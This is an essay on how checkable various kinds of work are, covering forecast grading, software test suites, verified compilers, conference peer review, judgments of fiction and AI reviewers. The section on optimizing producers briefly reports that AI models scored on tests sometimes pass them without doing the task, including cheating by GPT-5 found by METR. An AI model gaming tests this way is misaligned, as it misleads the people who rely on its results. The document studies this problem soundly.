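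People can disagree about how accurate a forecast was even when all the numbers are available. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, predicted very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking the median of the individual predictions gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the last two figures are worse indicators, but the events alone can't settle that.

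### Is "hard to check" only hard to check now?

Some people who follow AI safety find reviews like this encouraging. They argue that much of the work people call hard to check is only hard to check now. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but six months later its predictions have come true or failed, and the results of decisions based on it help show whether its reasoning was sound. They accept that a theoretical research programme may remain in dispute for years. For other work, they think the main difficulty is delay, and that patient developers could wait for the results and perhaps train on them.

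The argument works for forecasts, and it usefully corrects anyone who puts long-range forecasts and poems in the same category. Strategy memos are a harder case. Suppose a memo advises a furniture maker to start selling in Poland. It predicts that Polish demand will grow by 5%, that the company's main rival will stay out, and that the new shops will break even within eighteen months. The company follows the advice, and after eighteen months the shops are losing money.

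The prediction about demand can be settled clearly. The rival did enter, but perhaps only because it saw the company do so, in which case the memo influenced the event it was predicting. The shops failed to break even, but the managers opened three instead of the ten the memo had recommended. The main claim, that entering Poland was better than staying out, compares what happened with something that didn't, so events will never settle it. If the company had rejected the advice, even the prediction about the shops would have been untestable.

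Luck also makes it slow to tell good advisers from bad ones. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations work out 60% of the time and a bad one's 40%, and we start out thinking an adviser is equally likely to be either. One success raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to 60%. Each further success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so reaching 95% takes eight more successes than failures. A good adviser would need about 40 memos to build that lead, or twenty years at two memos a year, assuming that the outcomes are independent and people agree on what counts as a success.

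Waiting settles some of the memo's claims but not its central recommendation. Writers can improve on this by attaching probabilities, dates and exact criteria to the claims that events can settle, as *AI 2027* partly did. A careful reader can also find some mistakes without waiting. Todd admits, for example, that he misjudged how scores rise on a logarithmic trend, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A reader could have pointed out this error on the day he published.

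### Rating the resolution, the track record and the backtest

The table uses the same scale as before, on which a high score for delay means a short wait. Resolution is a check on whether the event happened. The other two checks measure how good a forecaster's probabilities are, using live or past questions.

| Dimension | Resolution | Live track record | Backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 3 | 2 | 1 |
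| Completeness | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Checking cost | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Openness | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The live track record gets 2 for both soundness and completeness because a few hundred correlated questions can make a poor forecaster look good or a good one look poor. The backtest gets 1 for soundness because leakage can't be detected from its scores. A clean reference model would raise that to 2. Neither covers counterfactual questions. The live track record gets 3 for openness because ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and scoring code, so Dominus, an outsider, could recompute the results. A reliable backtest needs an archive of what people knew on a given date and a model with a known training history, which fewer people have.

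The scores for delay assume questions a year or more ahead. A forecast of tomorrow's weather would get 3.

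## Software tests: fast and cheap, with partial coverage

Programmers can usually check their code in seconds or minutes by running tests, whereas forecasters may wait years to learn whether they were right. A test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Suppose a shop's website has a function that divides the price of an order by the number of items in it. One test might give the function 600 and 3 and check that it returns 200. Programmers collect their tests into a *test suite* and run the whole suite after every change.

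### What a pass and a failure show

If the function returns 150 for 600 and 3, it has a defect, provided the test's author got the expected answer right. One failure is enough to show this, just as one counterexample disproves a conjecture. A pass shows only that the function works for 600 and 3. It may still crash on an empty order by dividing by zero.

Programmers call tests "incomplete" when faulty programs pass because they think of a test suite as a way to find bugs. As a check of the claim "this program has a bug", a suite of correct tests is sound, because it never reports a bug that isn't there, but incomplete, because it misses many bugs that are. As a check of the claim "this program works", the same suite is complete but unsound.

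### How far testing can reach

The shop's function takes two 64-bit integers, whole numbers stored as 64 binary digits. Each can have 2⁶⁴ values, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years, and a million such computers would need about 10¹⁶ years. Most programs take far more input than two numbers.

Random tests can answer a narrower question, which is how often the function fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* independent random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

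(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. After a million, the limit is three in a million. Lowering it to one in a billion would require three billion tests without a failure, which would take three seconds at a billion tests a second.

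The bound holds only if the inputs that matter come from the same source as the tests. A tester who picks both numbers at random from all 64-bit values has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of picking zero as the number of items. At a billion tests a second, that would happen about once in 585 years, so the tests would almost certainly miss the crash, even though customers empty their baskets every day. The bound is even less useful against an attacker, who looks for the few inputs that break the program and uses only those.

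### Why the bound fails against an optimizing producer

The calculation also assumes that the programmer submits only one program and finishes it before the tester draws the tests. But an optimizing producer can submit many and keep whichever one passes.

According to the formula, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1%. A program that fails on 2% of inputs passes 300 random tests with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.23%. If a producer submits 1,000 such programs with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. A tester who sees only that program and applies the formula will conclude that it fails on less than 1% of inputs, when it actually fails on 2%.

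The tester can correct for this by counting the attempts. With *N* submissions, the limit becomes about (3 + ln *N*)/*n*. For 1,000 submissions and 300 tests that is 3.3%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 990 tests. So blind retrying roughly triples the number of tests needed in this case but doesn't make testing useless.

The correction works only if the producer learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. If the producer can see the tests, no such formula applies, because a program can be right on every tested input and wrong on all the others. The tester then has to draw new tests after the program is final. In practice, models trained or scored on tests sometimes pass them without doing the task, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported many cases of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.

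### What reviewers think of code that passes

Even code written without any attempt to game its tests can pass them and still be unfit for use. In open-source projects, anyone can read the code and propose changes, and *maintainers* decide which changes to merge into the official version. Besides correct behaviour, they look for clear code, documentation and new tests that will detect whether later edits break the change.

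METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects, a JavaScript library and a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and scored its work with tests that the developers had written and the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time.

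METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, and none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows how often each kind of problem appeared.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
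| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated the two groups on the main function and little else. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time a developer had needed for the whole task. Four submissions are too few for reliable percentages, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. These projects also have stricter standards than most software.

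METR (2026) ran a larger study that dealt with some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set of 500 repair jobs. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. It also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

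The share of AI patches that passed the tests was about 35 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. METR divided the merge rates by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. This reduced the gap to 24 points. On the adjusted measure, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

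The adjustment treats every rejection of a human patch as noise. Some rejections probably were noise, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. But if the projects' standards have risen since those patches were merged, some of the rejections were justified, and the right figure lies between 24 and 35 points.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which tests were never meant to detect. They rejected others for breaking something else or not fixing the reported problem, so the tests had passed incorrect patches. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. But each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The newest model in the study, Claude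 4.5 Sonnet, was more than a year old by December 2026.

Estimates of AI ability depend heavily on how the work is checked. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. The estimates are rough because most of the tasks are short, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error.

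### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject valid work. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid work for only one task. The sample was small and not random.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the tasks most likely to contain such errors, the 138 out of 500 that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be flawed.

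The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required details of one particular solution. One task asks for a diagram tool to recognise type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't ask for. For example, a developer had fixed three problems in a mathematics library with one change, and the task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

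The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set, and the audit did not examine 362 of the tasks in that set. METR's figure of one task in 27 measures something different, because a test that could reject correct work does no harm when the patches it rejects are wrong anyway.

If those 82 tasks rejected every correct solution that didn't match the original, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the benchmark. The best published score was 80.9%, which would leave only about 3 points for further progress. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to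 reproduce original fixes or exact task details from memory. So a high score may partly reflect what a model saw in training, as in a leaky backtest of forecasts.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the tasks to be broken. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

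Some of the broken tasks must have accepted solutions, because the best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored much above 70%. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the flaw the engineers cited most often was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents cited this flaw for only 4.1%.

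OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to developers having written the tests to confirm one specific change they had already made, often after a long discussion with colleagues, so the tests are a poor standard for judging other people's solutions. Running a test suite costs almost nothing, but checking whether the suite was any good took several rounds of expert review.

### Random testing of ordinary compilers

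Compilers allow an unusually direct comparison between testing and proof, because developers test them heavily and one research group has proved a compiler correct. A compiler translates code in a language such as C into instructions that a processor can run. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without warning.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs. Because nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, they compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

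"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including several that companies use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, mistranslated a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

One experiment used Csmith, a random program generator, to test successive versions of two compilers, GCC and LLVM, on a million programs. GCC 4.5 mistranslated about 54 programs in a million, and LLVM 2.8 about two. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect record over a million programs would only have shown that the rate was probably below three in a million. The rates also apply only to the kind of program that Csmith generated, which at the time had no text strings, decimal numbers or recursive functions. The compilers' developers had already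 fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith had found, so the later versions probably did better on its programs than on others.

These results may also support testing, because mistranslations were rare even on strange random programs, and ordinary code resembles the developers' own tests much more closely. Yang and colleagues reply that unusual code matters too. It includes code for operating systems and embedded equipment, as well as code that other programs generate, and people who write it can run into compiler bugs quite often.

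### What CompCert's proof guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presented it in 2009. He and his colleagues wrote most of the compiler, together with the proof, in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant similar to Lean. The theorem covers every source program *S*, every compiled program *C* and every behaviour *B* except a crash or other undefined operation:

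if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* has behaviour *B*, then *C* has behaviour *B*.

If the compiler produces code, that code behaves as the source program specifies. "Behaviour" includes whether the program stops and all its interactions with the outside world. One proof therefore covers infinitely many programs, including the strange ones that Csmith generates.

As Leroy points out, a compiler that refused to compile anything would also satisfy the theorem. The proof shows that CompCert is sound, meaning it never silently produces wrong code, but not that it is complete. Leroy leaves it to testing to show that the compiler succeeds on the programs people care about.

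The proof doesn't have to cover every step of compilation directly. One step decides which of a program's values to keep in the processor's few registers, its fastest storage. The method for this choice is difficult to prove correct, so CompCert lets unproved code propose an assignment. A small proved checker then confirms, among other things, that no two values needed at the same time share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops. As with Lean's kernel, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the proposal was produced.

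### What testing still found

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert as hard as the other compilers, and at first they found bugs. Six bugs, all in an early stage of compilation that the proof did not yet cover, made CompCert silently produce wrong code. Two more arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, a separate program that turns the compiler's output into machine code, caught the oversized numbers.

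Leroy's team then extended the proof to more of the early stage. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and the version then in development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation. If each test took ten seconds, six years would be enough for about 19 million programs, and the 3/*n* rule would put the error rate below one in six million. The proof supports a much stronger conclusion for the parts it covers, while the tests are the main evidence for the rest.

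Later experience with CompCert fits the same pattern. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the compiler's known bugs and found none in the proved parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code writes out the processor's instructions. One bug in the routine for copying blocks of memory produced wrong code without warning on four processor families.

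Several other bugs were in the formal description of the hardware, which was wrong about which registers some operations overwrite. No wrong code seems to have resulted, because CompCert happened not to keep long-lived values in those registers. But someone could have added a new optimization, proved it correct against the faulty description, and still produced wrong code. Mathematicians face a similar risk when a Lean statement doesn't match what they intended.

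Monniaux and Boulmé see most of these bugs as ordinary engineering mistakes, and they recommend systematically testing every case in the unproved code.

The theorem also doesn't cover source programs that do something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. AbsInt, which sells the compiler, advises customers in *The structure of CompCert* to rule out such errors separately. And the theorem takes the source program as given, so if a programmer asks for the wrong calculation, CompCert will translate it faithfully.

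### What the proof cost

Leroy puts the original work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 76% were proof. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of university slides, puts the total by 2018 at about 100,000 lines and six person-years. Both figures predate AI systems that could write formal proofs on a large scale. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, so the proof part of a similar compiler would probably take much less work today. Experts would still have to write, or at least read, the formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

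Users also get slower code. In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, CompCert's code ran about 7% slower than GCC's at its first level of optimization and 12% slower at the second, though more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code. Developers of an ordinary compiler can adopt a faster technique as soon as it passes the tests, while CompCert's developers first have to prove that it is safe.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) gives an example from Framatome, which builds control systems for nuclear power plants. Engineers draw a diagram of a function, such as reactor shutdown, and a program turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that the C matches the diagram. CompCert then compiles the C. The generated C is full of small memory copies, and CompCert translated each one separately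 because none of its optimizations could change them. Combining neighbouring copies is an obvious improvement, but it required new proofs and changes to the formal account of memory copying. The work also replaced some of the unproved copying code with a proved version.

Regulators also ask for evidence beyond the theorem. In March 2026 CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had qualified for use on a flight computer in the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft, after what they called "a huge effort".

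Formal proof suits compilers because they have an easily stated goal, which is that the compiled program must behave like the source code. Few other programs have such a clear goal. Yang and colleagues note that even for ordinary compilers, nobody has precisely specified many of the conditions a proof would have to establish. A proof also wouldn't help with the documentation and style problems that METR's reviewers found. For most software, the realistic way to improve on a test suite is to add a reviewer.

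### Scoring tests, review and proof

Scores again run from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). The test suite checks whether a program works, the maintainer's review checks whether a patch is fit to merge, and CompCert's proof checks whether compiled code matches its source.

| Dimension | Test suite | Maintainer's review | CompCert's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Completeness | 2 | 2 | 2 |
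| Coverage | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking cost | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Agreement | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Openness | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The test suite gets 1 for soundness because its tests cover so few inputs and because an optimizing producer can search for a way to pass them. It gets 2 for completeness because real suites, unlike ideal ones, contain tests that reject correct work. CompCert also gets 2 for completeness because it may reject a valid program.

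The cost scores leave out preparation. Including it would lower the proof's score most and the test suite's less. A review takes about an hour of an expert's time for each patch, and only the few people who know a project well can do it. Anyone with the code and its tests can run the suite, although companies often keep both private.

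## Fiction and research papers: judgment without a final answer

METR's maintainers judged code partly by standards that no test could encode. Readers of fiction and reviewers of research papers rely mostly on such standards, so people usually place these two domains at the bottom of the scale.

Fiction and research papers do well on some dimensions, though. Anyone who can read English can finish a 450-word story and form an opinion of it in a few minutes, while a forecaster has to wait until next year to learn the outcome of next year's election. Far more people can judge the story than can read the Connes statement in Lean. Their opinion also covers the whole story, while a tablebase gives only one property of a chess move.

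No fact can settle a dispute about the quality of a story or paper. Two people who disagree about a story can reread it and argue, but they have nothing like the final position of a chess game to show who is right. Researchers can't measure how often readers are right, so they usually measure how often readers agree.

### Two committees, one set of papers

The best evidence on research papers comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers score each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends whether to accept it. In 2014 the program chairs randomly picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

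| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Each of them rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, so they were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. They agreed least on which papers to select for special presentation, where one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in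 common.

The 23.0% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers raises the rate to 26.6%. Area chairs had marked many of their decisions as ones that could go either way, and treating those near misses as agreement lowers the rate to 16.0%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about facts, such as an incorrect proof that only one committee found. A mathematician could settle that kind of dispute, but not one about whether a correct result is interesting.

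No conference has repeated the experiment since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead used public review scores from another conference, ICLR, to simulate second committees for papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend even though annual submissions grew about 24-fold. The true rate at ICLR may be a little higher, because the same method predicted 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 experiment, where the real figure was 26.6%.

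### Correcting for luck

Two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate we would expect if each judge kept the same acceptance rate but decided at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

In 2014 the committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, so *p*ₒ is 0.741. The first accepted 25.9% of papers and the second 26.5%. By chance, both would accept 0.259 × 0.265 = 0.069 of the papers and both would reject 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.545, which makes *p*ₑ about 0.613. Therefore

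κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33.

The committees achieved about a third of the agreement that chance had left to achieve. The 2021 figures give 0.34.

Kappa can mislead when judges give nearly everything the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. The scientists rated most criticisms correct, so kappa's estimate of chance agreement is roughly 80%. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, uses an estimate of roughly 20% and gives a score of 0.82. The same verdicts count as "fair" agreement on one measure and "almost perfect" on the other, so it is safer to look at the raw percentages as well.

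### What agreement leaves open

High agreement would not show that reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. They argue that if mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, because a shared mistake would shut out the same kind of paper everywhere. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, they found 427 that other venues later published.

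Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

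That conclusion needs some care because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Citations also measure attention, which a useful dataset may attract more easily than a deep theorem. Still, among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their reviews correlated with citations at 0.25, more strongly than their scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also earns citations.

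Reviewers can be careful and still have low agreement. Two reviewers could agree completely about the rigour and originality of two papers but rank them differently because one puts 70% of the weight on rigour and the other 30%.

| | Rigour | Originality | Score with 70% on rigour | Score with 30% on rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Paper B | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Two reviewers can prefer different papers without either making a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for reviewers who are generally harsh or generous, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Some of that half probably arose because reviewers weighted the same qualities differently. Cortes and Lawrence recommend that reviewers score each quality separately and that the program committee agree on how to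 combine the scores.

### Expert and general readers of fiction

Judgments of fiction can depend on who is reading. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing to imitate celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

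Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they saw the two excerpts with a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online.

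Chakrabarty and colleagues also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, then repeated the comparison for those authors. They report the results as odds ratios, and the table gives the approximate share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
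| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, general readers and experts gave opposite answers about which prose was better. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, studied the reasons readers gave in an earlier round with fewer general readers. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect, while experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Both groups described real features of the text, so a publisher who wants to sell novels and an editor of a literary magazine could reasonably trust different readers.

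The experts came to favour the AI prose after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also removed much of what makes AI prose recognisable, such as frequent clichés. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone, but only 3% of those written by fine-tuned models.

In later interviews, the writers learned that they had often preferred AI prose. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some questioned their criteria for good writing. But they had learned only who wrote each passage, which is not evidence of how good it was, whereas a chess player who finds that a tablebase contradicts a favourite move learns something about the move itself.

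The study doesn't show that AI can write a better novel. The excerpts were short, and the human writers were imitating someone else instead of using their own voices. The fine-tuning comparison also covers different sets of authors, 50 before fine-tuning and 30 after.

### Agreement within a group and between groups

How much a group agreed on individual pairs was separate from how often it preferred AI. After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa for writing quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67. They usually agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better, but chose the AI one only 58% of the time. General readers chose AI 70% of the time but agreed little about particular pairs, with a kappa of 0.12.

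Adding judges can make a noisy verdict more stable. If two judges' verdicts have a correlation *r*, the average verdict of *k* judges has a correlation with that of another *k* similar judges of about

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the first comparison, 19 general readers and three experts judged the quality of each pair. Using kappa as a rough stand-in for *r*, the general readers' kappa of 0.08 gives a repeatability of 0.62 for a panel of 19, and the experts' kappa of 0.41 gives 0.68 for a panel of three. The two panels were about equally repeatable, but they preferred different writers. Adding judges would make either panel's verdict more stable but would not show which group to ask.

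In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59, with about four reviewers per paper. By the same formula, raising the correlation to 0.9 would take about 25 reviewers per paper, or nearly 230,000 reviews for that year's 9,122 submissions.

### The parts of a paper that have firmer checks

Some claims in a research paper are much easier to check than its overall merit. Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe an AI reviewer's criticism of the software behind a method for simulating molecules. The criticism was that the central calculation would fail if the examples the method learned from became too similar, and the reviewer got an error when it ran the code on such a case. Anyone with the code and a suitable computer can check whether the error occurs, but how much it matters is a judgment, and the scientists in the study agreed on the significance of a criticism only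 59.9% of the time, on a three-level scale.

A program can also look up each reference in a database to check that the cited paper exists, but it is harder to check that the paper supports the sentence citing it. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of scientific literature reviews with experts' ratings. The two correlated moderately (0.55) on whether a draft covered the expected papers, but the judge had trouble telling sound analysis from plausible errors.

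The strongest check on an experimental result is *replication*, in which another team repeats the experiment. This takes at least as long as the original experiment did. A small computing experiment might take an afternoon to repeat, but a trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five more. Replication also depends on another team having the money and motivation to do it. A failed replication may be the second team's fault, and a successful one shows that the effect is real but not that it was worth finding.

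Peer reviewers reach a verdict long before that. NeurIPS took four months to decide on its 2021 submissions, but much of that time went on assigning papers, waiting for replies and holding discussions, while the reading itself takes only hours.

### The case for AI reviewers

AI reviewers remove most of the waiting. Before the deadline for ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, a Google tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers, each within about 30 minutes, according to ICML. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses from the AAAI-26 conference, which added AI reviews to its process. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

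The scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study also rated AI reviews highly, judging 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% against 92.3%) but more often significant. GPT-5.2 was a leading model at the start of 2026, and later models are stronger.

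Agreement with human decisions is a less useful measure. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports an AI reviewer that matches the conference's decision 76.2% of the time, close to the roughly 77% that a second human committee at NeurIPS would have achieved. When human decisions are this noisy, a higher match rate may show only that the AI has learned a particular conference's habits.

Two reviewers can also match in overall accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. In Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, an automated reviewer had about the same balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers) as a second NeurIPS committee.

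| | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Rejects papers that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

The automated reviewer was far more lenient. A conference that relied on it would reject fewer good papers but accept many more weak ones, and a producer optimizing for acceptance could get past it more easily.

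AI reviewers also tend to repeat one another. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AIs, against 3% when both were human. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI committees could be much more consistent than the NeurIPS ones, and shared habits may be part of the explanation. Models from the same company agreed most, and some pairs from different companies agreed less than random committees would.

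Some of those habits favour AI writing. The experts in *LitReview Arena* ranked the human drafts first, but the AI judge rated them 310 on a chess-style Elo scale and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. For fiction, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no relation between AI and human ratings of surprise in stories by human writers, with a rank correlation of 0.01.

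People may not notice how much AI is already involved in peer review. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers and papers to a rule that banned AI or one that allowed limited help. Acceptance rates under the two rules differed by only half a percentage point. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, so the experiment measures the effect of the rule better than the effect of AI.

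### Rubrics and what they leave out

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a judge scores one at a time. Its main attraction is that small errors can average out. On a set of written tests for creativity in stories, experts agree only moderately on each test (average kappa 0.41), according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) notes that they agree strongly on the total. A rubric also shows writers what the judge wants and makes it possible to challenge a particular score.

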